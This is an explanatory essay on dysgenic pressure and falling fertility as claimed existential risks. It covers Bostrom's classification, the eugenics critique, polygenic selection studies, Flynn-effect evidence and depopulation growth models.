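# Dysgenics and fertility decline in arguments about existential risk and AI acceleration

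## What dysgenic pressure means and why Bostrom listed it as an existential risk

Dysgenic pressure is the claimed tendency of a population to lose genetic variants linked to valued traits because the people who carry them have fewer children. Writers on the long-term future nearly always have intelligence in mind. Some also worry that women in much of the world now have too few children to keep the population from shrinking. Either process would take generations. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed dysgenic pressure among the ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong, but gave reasons not to worry about it much. Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, have since discussed one or both ideas when asking how the world would fare if nobody built advanced AI.

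### Existential risk and the four classes

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and an existential risk is both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would count as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

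He then divided existential risks into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than people today. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realizes only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable, for instance because a single uploaded mind seized control. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually evolves until almost nothing people value remains.

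Bostrom classes dysgenic pressure as a crunch, which is a catastrophe only on certain views of what humanity is for. A crunch need not cause any early deaths. Most people would call it a disaster if civilization collapsed and their descendants lived in poverty ever after, but a comfortable society that stayed at roughly the present level for a million years would also be a crunch. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach to existential risk rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings; longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.) This objection applies more strongly to dysgenic pressure than to nuclear war, because someone who sees no duty to become posthuman can regard a slow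 loss of talent as a misfortune, even a grave one, without considering it comparable to extinction.

### Who has children, and how many are born

The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement level, the rate at which each generation replaces itself, is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some children die before they can become parents. If fertility stays below that level, the population shrinks generation after generation, which is called depopulation.

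Arguments about population decline often confuse how many children are born with which people have them. Imagine a country where half the women score high on some test and half score low. If the high scorers have one child each and the low scorers three, the average is two, so the population roughly holds steady while its make-up shifts. If both groups have 1.4 children, the make-up stays the same and each generation is about a third smaller than the one before. Only the first case could involve dysgenic pressure, and the birth figures alone do not establish it. The shift is genetic only to the extent that the difference in scores comes from genes. If the difference comes from schooling, better schools would undo it.

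The two processes can even work against each other. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the group has kept growing although many members leave. Groups like this make up a larger share of each new generation, so if living conditions stayed as they are now, he argued, Malthus would eventually be right and population would press on resources again. On this reasoning, differential reproduction, the mechanism behind the dysgenic worry, gives reason to doubt that birth rates will stay low forever.

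### The 2002 entry, step by step

Bostrom's entry on "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are his) is four short paragraphs long. He lists it third among the crunches, which he meant to rank roughly by probability. It comes after resource depletion and a world government that stifles progress, and before the possibility that posthuman technology proves too hard to develop.

Bostrom's argument starts from the possibility that an advanced civilization needs a sufficiently large fraction of intellectually talented people. He did not say how large, or how anyone would recognize the threshold. He then wrote that "in some places" intellectual achievement and fertility seem to correlate negatively, but he named no places and cited no study. If selection of this kind went on long enough, he argued, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he called *homo philoprogenitus*,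 lover of many offspring.

Bostrom's argument rests on two assumptions that he did not support. The first is that differences in achievement are partly hereditary. Unless they are, a correlation between achievement and family size does not amount to natural selection. The second is that the decline would be permanent. By his own definition, a decline that humanity could reverse is not an existential catastrophe, and he gave no reason why selection could not later change direction. The dysgenic future he described also has plenty of children in it, so anyone who cites his entry to support fears about depopulation has misread it.

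He then gave three replies to his own suggestion. The first was that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, a change known as the Flynn effect, although he added that it was not settled whether the gains reflected important mental abilities. This reply bears more on the premise about civilization than on the genetics. Scores could rise for environmental reasons while the relevant genetic variants became rarer, but a society depends on the abilities people actually have, and those had apparently not been falling.

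Bostrom's second reply was that genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. His third was that human evolution is so slow that "other developments" would make the issue moot before it had any significant effect. Here he cited a transhumanist FAQ that he had helped to write and a book on nanomedicine, so his support came from technology forecasts rather than population genetics.

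Both replies depend on continued technological progress, as Bostrom recognized. He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and wanted the possibility kept in mind without letting it dominate. But he added that if technological and economic development slowed down substantially, "we would have to take a closer look at the crunch scenarios." The later argument about AI relies on this condition. If "other developments" make slow genetic change irrelevant, someone who expects those developments to stall can no longer dismiss it on that ground. A short pause in one technology would hardly meet Bostrom's condition, which concerns development in general.

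In the same paper, Bostrom recommends getting superintelligence early because it would help to reduce other risks, but he does not include dysgenic pressure in that argument. His worked example is nanotechnology, where a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive self-replicating machines and the defenses against them.

Unlike dysgenic pressure, falling fertility was not on Bostrom's list of existential risks. In his discussion of bangs, he included "gradual loss of human fertility" among the hazards he had left out because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, along with supervolcanoes, solar flares and air pollution. The phrase could mean that people cannot have children or that they choose not to. On the second reading, he added only that a collective decision to stop reproducing, which the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement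 hopes for, appears unlikely. He did not name depopulation among the crunches either, which is more surprising, since a shrinking population that lost the capacity to innovate would fit that class rather well.

In 2013 Bostrom replaced the scheme with a plainer one: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation replaced the crunch. In this category, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because civilization collapses for good, levels off, or repeatedly collapses and recovers. Dysgenic pressure no longer had its own entry, but in a note he mentioned an irreversibly degenerating gene pool as one conceivable reason why a civilization that had already collapsed might not recover. In the 2002 version, the loss of talent had itself caused the crunch.

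### The eugenic history of the idea

The British scientist Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by influencing who has children. "Dysgenic" is its opposite. In 1915, the American David Starr Jordan applied it to modern warfare, which he thought damaged the population by killing physically healthy men and sparing the disabled who stayed at home. The word has implied a ranking of people ever since, and someone who calls a pattern of births dysgenic is saying that the wrong people are having children. A neutral phrase such as "selection against variants associated with test scores" would describe the same data without that judgment.

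Fear of dysgenic trends led governments to restrict immigration, ban interracial marriage and forcibly sterilize people, as the philosopher Émile P. Torres recounts in the January 2023 Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. California alone sterilized some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. The American programs sterilized poor, disabled and mentally ill people, and disproportionately women from racial minorities. Nazi Germany moved from mass sterilization to murder.

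Demographers were heavily involved in the eugenics movement in the early twentieth century and largely rejected it in the decades after the Second World War, according to Sear (2021) in *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*. Sear writes that the field now faces the return of eugenics to mainstream academic discussion. *Elites Against Extinction*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes extinction as a favorite eugenic theme and faults a 424-page history of ideas about human extinction for never using the word "eugenics".

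### The charge against the listing

Torres, who was a longtermist until about 2019, treats the 2002 entry as evidence that this tradition lives on among people who study existential risk. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru broadened the charge in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL bundle". The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they believe motivate the effort to build artificial general intelligence. They trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their summary on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they add that the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build such systems, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, they cite Bostrom's dysgenic entry as a sign of this inheritance. *Whose Safety?* (2026)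 repeats the charge and argues that the intellectual roots of AI safety lie in a second wave of eugenics.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom raised the possibility of dysgenic pressure, gave three reasons against it and proposed no policy to change who has children. Truthdig's quotation from the paper ends at *homo philoprogenitus*, where his first counterargument begins. He did not rank dysgenic births with nuclear war as a pressing danger, though readers who know the entry only from its critics could easily think he did.

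In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the archives of a 1990s mailing list where, as a student, he had used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the message in *Apology for an Old Email*. There he raised the question of whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He noted that some bioethicists use the word broadly enough to cover genetic screening of embryos during IVF, an established practice in Britain and the United States. He favored wide parental choice in such screening, including some uses that would count as enhancement. On whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, he said that it was not his field and left the question to others. Torres took this to mean that he still treated the original claim as possibly true. After an investigation,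 Oxford University told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

Defenders of enhancement rely most on the distinction between parental choice and state control. The transhumanist FAQ, largely Bostrom's work according to Truthdig, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programs and their "racialist and classist assumptions". The distinction seems to me a sufficient answer, in principle, to the history of forced sterilization, since a couple choosing among embryos is not a government operating on its citizens. It is a weaker answer to Gebru and Torres, who count enhancement by choice as the second wave of eugenics. On their account, Bostrom's own second reply, that parents will soon be able to select for intellect, describes another instance of it. The FAQ's rejection of coercion cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is whether it is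 objectionable to rank possible children by expected intelligence when nobody is forced to.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan argues that Torres writes as if everyone who accepts one of the seven outlooks accepts the others, when an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. This is a fair point against guilt by association, but it does little to defend people who wrote about dysgenics themselves.

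The critics' most useful evidence concerns sources. In a 2017 chapter, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, and Truthdig looked up the three papers they cited, all from the 1970s and 1980s. According to one, earlier studies had missed the negative relationship partly because they left out "nonwhites", who on average had more children and lower test scores. A correlation that depends on including them also reflects every other difference between Black and white Americans at the time, including schooling and income, so it is very little evidence about genes. The critics are right that the claim entered the literature on existential risk with weak support and a disreputable history, and that a more careful author would have said so.

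Eugenicists predicted that talent would decline in the population and used the prediction to justify cruelty. That history doesn't settle whether people who carry genetic variants associated with education have fewer children today, or how much the average changes in a generation if they do. Nobody could check this in DNA in 2002, but geneticists now can with polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of many variants on a single trait.

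## What genetic studies show about selection and intelligence

To build a polygenic score, researchers first test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, one at a time, for a statistical link with a trait. The strongest variant for education accounts for only about 0.1% of the differences in schooling among Icelanders. A score that combines the effects of many variants predicts the trait better, though still weakly. Researchers usually express the score in standard deviations.

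Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences between people. Estimates reach about 40% for years of education and about 50% for cognitive tests. *Beyond additive genetic effects*, a study of school tests taken by 936,708 Norwegians, found that inherited variants and people's tendency to marry others like themselves could not fully explain family resemblance without environmental effects. Even a highly heritable trait can change a great deal when everyone's environment changes.

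### How selection moves an average

Let *g* be a person's genetic value for a trait, meaning the summed effects of all the relevant variants they carry. Let *w* be their relative fertility, which is their number of children divided by the population average. A child's genetic value lies on average midway between its parents' values, so the next generation's mean is the parents' mean with each parent counted in proportion to *w*. Since *w* averages 1, the change over one generation is

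mean(*gw*) − mean(*g*) = cov(*g*, *w*).

Geneticists call this the Robertson–Price identity. It leaves out mutation and migration, and it holds regardless of why carriers of some variants have more children. In the imaginary country, high scorers have one child each and low scorers have three, so *w* is 0.5 for high scorers and 1.5 for low scorers. If the high scorers' genetic values were 5 points above the mean and the low scorers' were 5 points below it, the next generation's mean would be 2.5 points lower.

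The breeder's equation is a simple case of the same rule. Suppose fertility depends only on the trait itself, *P*, so that *w* = 1 + *b*(*P* − mean *P*), and suppose genes and environment are uncorrelated. Write V_P for the variance of the trait and V_A for the variance of genetic values. The average parent, counted once per child, then differs from the population by *S* = cov(*P*, *w*) = *b*V_P. The genetic change is *R* = cov(*g*, *w*) = *b*V_A. Heritability, *h*², is V_A/V_P, so

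*R* = *h*²*S*.

If parents, counted once for each child they have, average one IQ point below their generation, and heritability is 0.5, their children will average half a point below that generation. The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that genes affect fertility only through IQ.

### Iceland

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined DNA data with a nearly complete genealogy of Icelanders born since 1910. They used data from 278,948 people outside Iceland to set the weights in a genetic score for educational attainment. Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. The correlation among women disappeared when the researchers excluded children born to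 mothers aged 21 or younger.

Schooling explained only part of the link between high genetic scores and having fewer children. Women with high scores had fewer children even when they had no more education than other women. Men with higher scores also had fewer children, although men with more schooling had, if anything, slightly more. Applying the breeder's equation to education and family size would therefore have given the wrong strength of selection and, for Icelandic men, even the wrong direction.

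To turn these differences into a rate, Kong and colleagues derived a formula that allows for the age at which people have children. For each sex, the yearly change in the average score is approximately

*e*/(*nT*) − *d* ln(*n*/2)/*T*²,

where *n* is the average number of children, *e* the difference in that number per standard deviation of score, *T* the average age at childbirth, and *d* the delay in years per standard deviation. The part with the logarithm is there because, in a growing population, people who start families later leave fewer descendants by any given date. Icelandic women in the sample averaged 2.84 children and men 2.73, and the mean of the two sexes' results is a fall of 0.0104 standard deviations a decade. When *n* drops below two, the logarithm changes sign. In a shrinking population, the later births of high scorers would thus work slightly in their favor.

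Average polygenic scores for educational attainment fell among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The decline was 0.0122 standard deviations per decade among those born from 1940 on. It looked steeper among older people, mainly because high scorers live longer, so more of them were still alive to give DNA. Kong and colleagues considered 0.010 standard deviations per decade a reasonable estimate for the whole period.

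Converting the decline in the polygenic score for education into IQ points takes more assumptions. Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, each standard deviation of the polygenic score was associated with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline equals 0.038 points a decade. But the score captured only 3.74% of the variation in education, and Kong and colleagues assumed that a complete score would capture 30%. If the missing variants behave like the measured ones, a complete score would fall faster by the square root of 30/3.74, or 2.8 times, which is why they wrote that the full genetic component could be declining two to three times as fast. Each standard deviation of the complete score would also be worth 2.8 times as many IQ points. Together, these two adjustments multiply the decline by eight, to 0.30 IQ points a decade, the figure Scott Alexander uses.

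Kong and colleagues tested the method with a weaker score that captured 2.52% of the variation. This score declined more slowly by a factor of 1.22, as the square-root rule predicts. The result is encouraging, but the step from 2.52% to 3.74% is small compared with the extrapolation to 30%, and the test concerned fertility rather than IQ. About seven-eighths of the 0.3 points depends on variants that nobody had measured.

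### Britain and the United States

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, examined which groups are under the strongest selection. They calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 white British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health correlated with having fewer children, both among the participants and among their parents. The effects were typically several times larger in the lowest income group than in the highest, and also larger among people with little education. Among older mothers, these scores correlated with having more children.

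Their explanation comes from the economics of fertility. People who can earn more can better afford children (the income effect), but they also give up more pay for each hour they spend on childcare (the substitution effect). At low incomes, lost pay matters more and the substitution effect is stronger, so genetic variants that raise earning power are associated with having fewer children. At higher incomes, the two effects roughly cancel. If this is right, selection depends on wages, childcare and the timing of births, all of which can change within a generation.

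UK Biobank participants are volunteers, and when Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reweighted the sample to resemble the eligible population, the estimated effects of selection grew by an average of 48%. They still described the effects on measured scores as small and thought it "probably too early to tell" whether selection matters much for population averages.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, repeated the analysis with 8,827 white participants in a survey of older Americans. They followed three generations by counting participants' siblings, children and grandchildren, and in each generation selection disfavored variants linked with education. This selection therefore began before the welfare programs of the 1960s, so those programs did not start it. The results fit the economic theory less well than the British results did. Selection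 was stronger among poor and unmarried people, as the theory predicts, but not among the less educated.

After correcting for noise in the score, they estimated a genetic change in cognitive performance of −0.055 standard deviations a generation. Multiplying this by the square root of a heritability of 0.51 and by the 15 IQ points in a standard deviation gives a loss of 0.589 points a generation, or about 0.2 a decade. They wrote that this "can only be considered a guess". Selection on several health traits was just as strong.

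### Opposite patterns in men and women

National registers record births across whole populations, and they show that the link between education and fertility can differ by sex. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, studied people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education averaged 2.14 children and women with higher education 1.74. For men the order was reversed, at 1.64 and 1.98. Some of the gap among men may be an artifact, because the register links a father to a child only if the mother names him, and poorly educated fathers are probably missing most often.

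The more complete Nordic registers show the same pattern for men. *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* (Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues, 2018) found that the least educated men had the fewest children in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, in every cohort studied. The least educated women used to have the most children, but by the cohorts born in the early 1970s that difference had practically vanished in every country except Finland, mostly because less educated women were having fewer children than before. The Nordic countries are unusual in this. According to *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019*, university-educated women born in the late 1960s had on average 0.36 fewer children than women with primary education across 15 European countries.

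Norway also has test scores from military conscription. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, matched them to records of the children of 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Higher-scoring men became fathers later but had more children overall, largely because many of the lowest scorers had none. If every child had inherited the father's score, the next generation would have averaged about 0.5 IQ points higher. Bratsberg and Rogeberg offered this only as a summary of the pattern, since they had no scores for women.

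The register data refute the general claim that less able people have more children. They are weaker evidence against genetic decline because among men in Iceland, too, education and the genetic variants linked with it had opposite relationships with number of children.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Over a much longer period, selection seems to have favored the variants that it now disfavors. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. Over the last 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Nearly all of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago. For schooling, they found the same trend when they took the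 variants' effects from East Asian studies or from comparisons within families, so the trend is unlikely to be an artifact of European ancestry.

They warned against reading this as a history of intelligence. Nobody could have measured schooling or test performance in a preliterate society, and the variants overlap heavily with others that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on something else. The same caution applies to the modern decline. Still, selection can clearly change direction, since the schooling score rose in ancient times and has fallen in modern Iceland. Iceland's fall of 0.010 standard deviations a decade is about 16 times faster than the average ancient rise, although the two scores are not strictly comparable.

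### What the decline would add up to

If the modern estimates are right, Iceland's decline of 0.3 points a decade would lower average IQ by about 2.3 points between 2025 and 2100, and the American decline of a little over 0.2 points a decade would lower it by about 1.6. Most people would never notice a change of that size in the average.

A small fall in the average would cause a proportionally larger fall in the number of people with very high scores. Under a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score above 130. If the mean falls by 2.5 points and the spread stays the same, that share drops to 1.5%, a loss of about a third. The share above 145 falls by more than 40%. If science and technology depend mainly on people with such scores, a small shift in the average could do disproportionate harm. The decline would also continue after 2100. Five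 centuries at the Icelandic rate would lower the average by 15 points and leave only about one person in 750 above 130, compared with one in 44 now.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the rate and the spread stay constant. Selection that depends on early births and low wages is unlikely to hold steady for five centuries. The spread may also change, because people tend to marry others with similar education, which increases genetic variation in the next generation and could leave more people at the high end than the calculation implies. For this century, the figures are small enough to support Bostrom's reply that human evolution is slow.

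### From scores to ability

A falling polygenic score means that some variants are becoming rarer, but it is harder to determine how much ability is lost with them, because a score can predict a trait for reasons other than the effect of a person's own genes. Morris, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*, describe three such reasons. Groups with different ancestry may also live differently, so variants more common in East Asia would "predict" chopstick use. Educated parents may give their children a home full of books as well as their genes. And when educated people marry each other, variants that affect education become correlated.

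Morris and colleagues tested this in 1,095 British families with DNA from both parents and a child. Each standard deviation increase in the child's genetic score for education was associated with a 0.340 standard deviation increase in school achievement at 16. Adjusting for the parents' scores reduced this by about a third, to 0.223. The 3.8 IQ points that Kong and colleagues attached to each standard deviation may therefore overstate the effect of a person's own variants, though this result doesn't undermine the finding that the variants are becoming rarer. The part associated with the parents' scores may also reflect a real effect, since a generation with fewer of these variants might provide its children with fewer books, but libraries and schools can provide books to anyone.

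Education is also a poor stand-in for intelligence, because people stay in school partly because they are patient, healthy or well supported. Kong and colleagues suggested that their score partly reflects long-term planning and delayed gratification, and it was also associated with less smoking and lower body mass. Since the link with fertility in Iceland came from early births, selection may be acting on patience more than on reasoning. In that case, the unmeasured variants that affect reasoning may be declining more slowly than assumed, which would make the eightfold extrapolation too large.

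None of these scores can rank populations. Researchers derive most of them from people of European ancestry, and the measured variants are often only markers for nearby causal ones. The correlation between marker and cause differs between populations, as do the environments. *The Bell Curve Revisited* tests claims from Herrnstein and Murray's 1994 book, including their claim that less able Americans have more children. It omits racial comparisons because its method cannot make them without bias. Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, lists the small number of studies of nonwhite populations among the main sources of error in the field. The estimates of decline come from Icelanders and white Americans and cannot simply be extended to all of humanity.

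### The Flynn effect and earlier forecasts

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, according to two meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts. That rise is ten times as fast as the genetic decline estimated for Iceland. At that pace, less than eight years of gains would make up for the genetic loss projected to 2100. Kong and colleagues themselves concluded that environmental gains of this size would more than offset any genetic decline and hide it.

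The gains have since stopped or reversed in some places. The Danish study cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, Dutton and Lynn proposed that falling scores in Finland reflect a dysgenic decline that the earlier gains had hidden. The same review mentions more ordinary explanations for Norway, such as outdated vocabulary questions and reliance on digital tools for arithmetic.

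Comparing brothers is the best test of whether genetic selection explains changes in intelligence scores. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have the most children cannot explain why younger brothers score differently from older ones. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991 and found that differences within families reproduced the rise, turning point and fall in scores. Their summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, describes any genetic effect over the period as negligible, though they could not identify the environmental cause. The falling scores are therefore not evidence of dysgenic pressure, though they may be a real problem for Norway.

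Earlier forecasts of declining intelligence were inaccurate. In the 1930s the psychologist Raymond Cattell, working with the Eugenics Society, tested ten-year-olds in Leicester and rural South Devon and concluded that national intelligence was falling. According to a 1937 review of his book, *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*, he feared that "citizens of inferior quality" would swamp Western civilization. When he tested ten-year-olds in Leicester again thirteen years later, their average score had risen slightly.

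Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* describes a larger test of the same fear. In June 1947, researchers set out to test every Scottish schoolchild born in 1936 and compare the results with a national survey from 1932. The average score had risen there too. Cattell may still have been right that selection was under way, since Kong and colleagues found education scores declining among Icelanders born in the same decades. But he was wrong to expect children's test scores to fall as a result.

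## Whether falling birth rates could end growth or endanger humanity

Falling birth rates would eventually reduce the number of scientists and inventors even if nobody's genes or abilities changed. The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) concluded in *Terra Incognita* that humanity has probably dropped below replacement fertility for the first time. The world's fertility rate is now about 2.2 children per woman, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That is roughly the global replacement level, which is higher than the level in rich countries because more children die young worldwide. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the economists warned against treating 2026 as the exact year of the crossing, because the two figures differ by a few hundredths of a child, less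 than the possible error in the data.

The main forecasts of when world population will peak differ by about thirty years. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion people, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it around 2056, at about 9 billion. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, has placed it in the 2070s, and IHME, at the University of Washington, in the 2060s. The forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions about countries where fertility is already very low. Some projections assume that fertility will rebound there, which Fernández-Villaverde thinks "does not make a lot of sense", according to AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*. Recent data support him, since births in 37 countries fell 9.3% short of the UN's projection.

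Birth rates have recently fallen most steeply in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick therefore expect that, within countries, better educated people will have more children than less educated people, the opposite of the pattern behind the dysgenic worry.

### Thirty billion more people

In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears extended the UN's medium projection beyond 2100. They assumed that every country would then move over a few decades to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, and stay there. Under that assumption, births fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million a year by 2350, and fewer than 30 billion people are born in the rest of human history. About 120 billion people have been born already, so in their 2025 book *After the Spike* they describe humanity's story as about four-fifths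 written. They chose 1.66 as an illustration, not a prediction. When they made the projection, 38% of the world's people lived in countries at or below that rate.

If women need to have 2.05 children on average to replace their generation but have 1.66, each generation is 19% smaller than the last. If a generation lasts thirty years, the population shrinks by about 0.7% a year.

Geruso and Spears write that their conclusions are the same whether fertility settles at 1.2, 1.66 or 1.8 children per woman. The number of future births is similar in each case, at 20 to 30 billion. But the rate greatly affects how long people would have to find a remedy. By their figures, births fall below 20 million a year in 2240 at a rate of 1.2, in 2345 at 1.66 and in 2495 at 1.8, so the highest rate allows 150 years more than the middle one.

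They also compare the births of 2350 with those of the ninth century, which makes the future look emptier than it would be, because many people in the ninth century died in childhood. If people live to 85, 20 million births a year can sustain 1.7 billion people. A shrinking population with as many births would be larger still, because its older generations are bigger. The world of 2350 would have about two billion people, roughly as many as in the late 1920s.

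### Whether birth rates would recover

All of this assumes that fertility stays low for centuries. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women had over their lives. In 24 countries, women born in some year averaged fewer than 1.9 children, and in none of those countries has a later generation averaged 2.1, according to the passages quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026).

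That is good evidence against a quick recovery, but it covers only women old enough to have finished having children, and we can't tell from a few decades of history what people will want in 2200. Karpf complains in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that Geruso and Spears's book dismisses out of hand the possibility that future generations will develop different preferences.

Governments have had little success in raising birth rates. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden each spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States, but in 2019 none of them had a higher fertility rate. The benefits may still have kept Nordic rates from falling further. An IHME study projects that policies supporting parents would limit the decline, leaving 30 countries with fertility below 1.3 in 2100, compared with 94 in its most likely scenario. One of its researchers,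 quoted by BioEdge, says most countries would still be below replacement.

Coercion did no better in Romania, which banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. The annual birth rate jumped, but women did not end up with more children over their lives, because the policy mainly changed when they had them.

Governments have found it easier to lower birth rates than to raise them. In the 1970s, before the one-child policy, China pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* describes a study by Babiarz and colleagues, which estimates that the campaign cut fertility by almost one birth per woman, about 31% of the country's decline before 1980. The campaign also led to some 180,000 additional "missing girls", through neglect or possibly infanticide. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears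 wrote that coercive policies had done terrible harm without changing overall fertility. The Chinese estimate suggests that their claim about overall fertility is too strong, but it isn't evidence that governments can raise birth rates.

Recovery might instead come from groups that never stopped having large families. The economist Robin Hanson expects insular religious communities such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews to grow until they replace today's dominant culture, though he expects innovation to stall for a long time first. Bostrom made a similar point about the Hutterites. Compound growth makes this more plausible, since a group of half a million that doubled every 25 years would pass a billion in 275 years.

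Geruso and Spears reply that such a high-fertility group would have to keep having many children and keep those children in the group. High-fertility groups used to average six children per woman and now often average 2.5, and many children leave their parents' way of life. Geruso and Spears also doubt that the social pressure that holds a small sect together would work on hundreds of millions of people. They cite an estimate that differences in fertility between families raise the next generation's fertility rate by only 4% in populations averaging fewer than three children. Simulations by another researcher suggest that a highly fertile minority would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

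The 4% figure provides little evidence about the Amish, since a tiny group barely affects a national average until it grows much larger. The question about retention is harder to answer because no such group has grown that large in a modern society. The demographers Raftery and Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10% chance of reversal from any cause. Hanson could accept that forecast and still expect the Amish to dominate the world's population after 2300.

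### Extinction and vulnerability

Very few people who worry about depopulation think that low fertility alone would cause human extinction. *Human Extinction* (2025), however, projects that the species could disappear in 334 years (369 in another passage) if fertility keeps falling. It also estimates that extinction would have taken 109 years if all births had stopped in 2024. Nothing in the record suggests that people everywhere will go on having fewer children until they have none. At a steady fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, a population of ten billion would take about 2,000 years to fall to ten thousand. Geruso and Spears themselves find "something silly" about following the projection down forever.

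They argue instead that a small population could die out in a disaster that a large one would survive. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and deflecting it costs the same amount however many people are in danger. If incomes per person are equal, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on ten million.

The argument is sound for threats of this kind, but the numbers chosen make the danger look greater than it is. At 0.7% a year, the population would take almost a thousand years to fall from ten billion to ten million. The two billion people alive in 2350 could raise as much money with a 0.5% tax as the larger world could with a 0.1% tax, provided they were as rich per person and still knew how to build the rockets. Geruso and Spears also leave out threats that become more or less likely as the population changes, so we can't conclude from their example whether total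 risk would rise.

Economic stagnation could do more damage than a small population would. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, notes the philosopher William MacAskill's worry that stagnation would prolong a period of high existential risk. Humanity might get stuck at a stage where it can destroy itself but has not yet developed adequate defenses. If so, the important question is whether a shrinking population would stop making progress.

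### Jones's model of growth from ideas

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) examined whether falling birth rates could end growth, using a standard economic model in which growth comes from new ideas. Many people can use the same idea at once without using it up. A builder who applies Pythagoras's theorem, for example, leaves it intact for everyone else. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population adds to that stock faster.

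Let *A* be the stock of knowledge and *N* the population. In the simplest version, everyone has some chance of discovering something, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

growth rate of *A* = α*N*.

If the population shrinks at rate η, then *N* at time *t* is *N*₀e^(−ηt). Write *g* for the present growth rate of knowledge, α*N*₀. Growth at time *t* is then *g*e^(−ηt), and adding it up over time gives

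ln(*A*ₜ/*A*₀) = (*g*/η)(1 − e^(−ηt)).

As time passes, the last term vanishes and knowledge approaches a ceiling of exp(*g*/η) times its present level.

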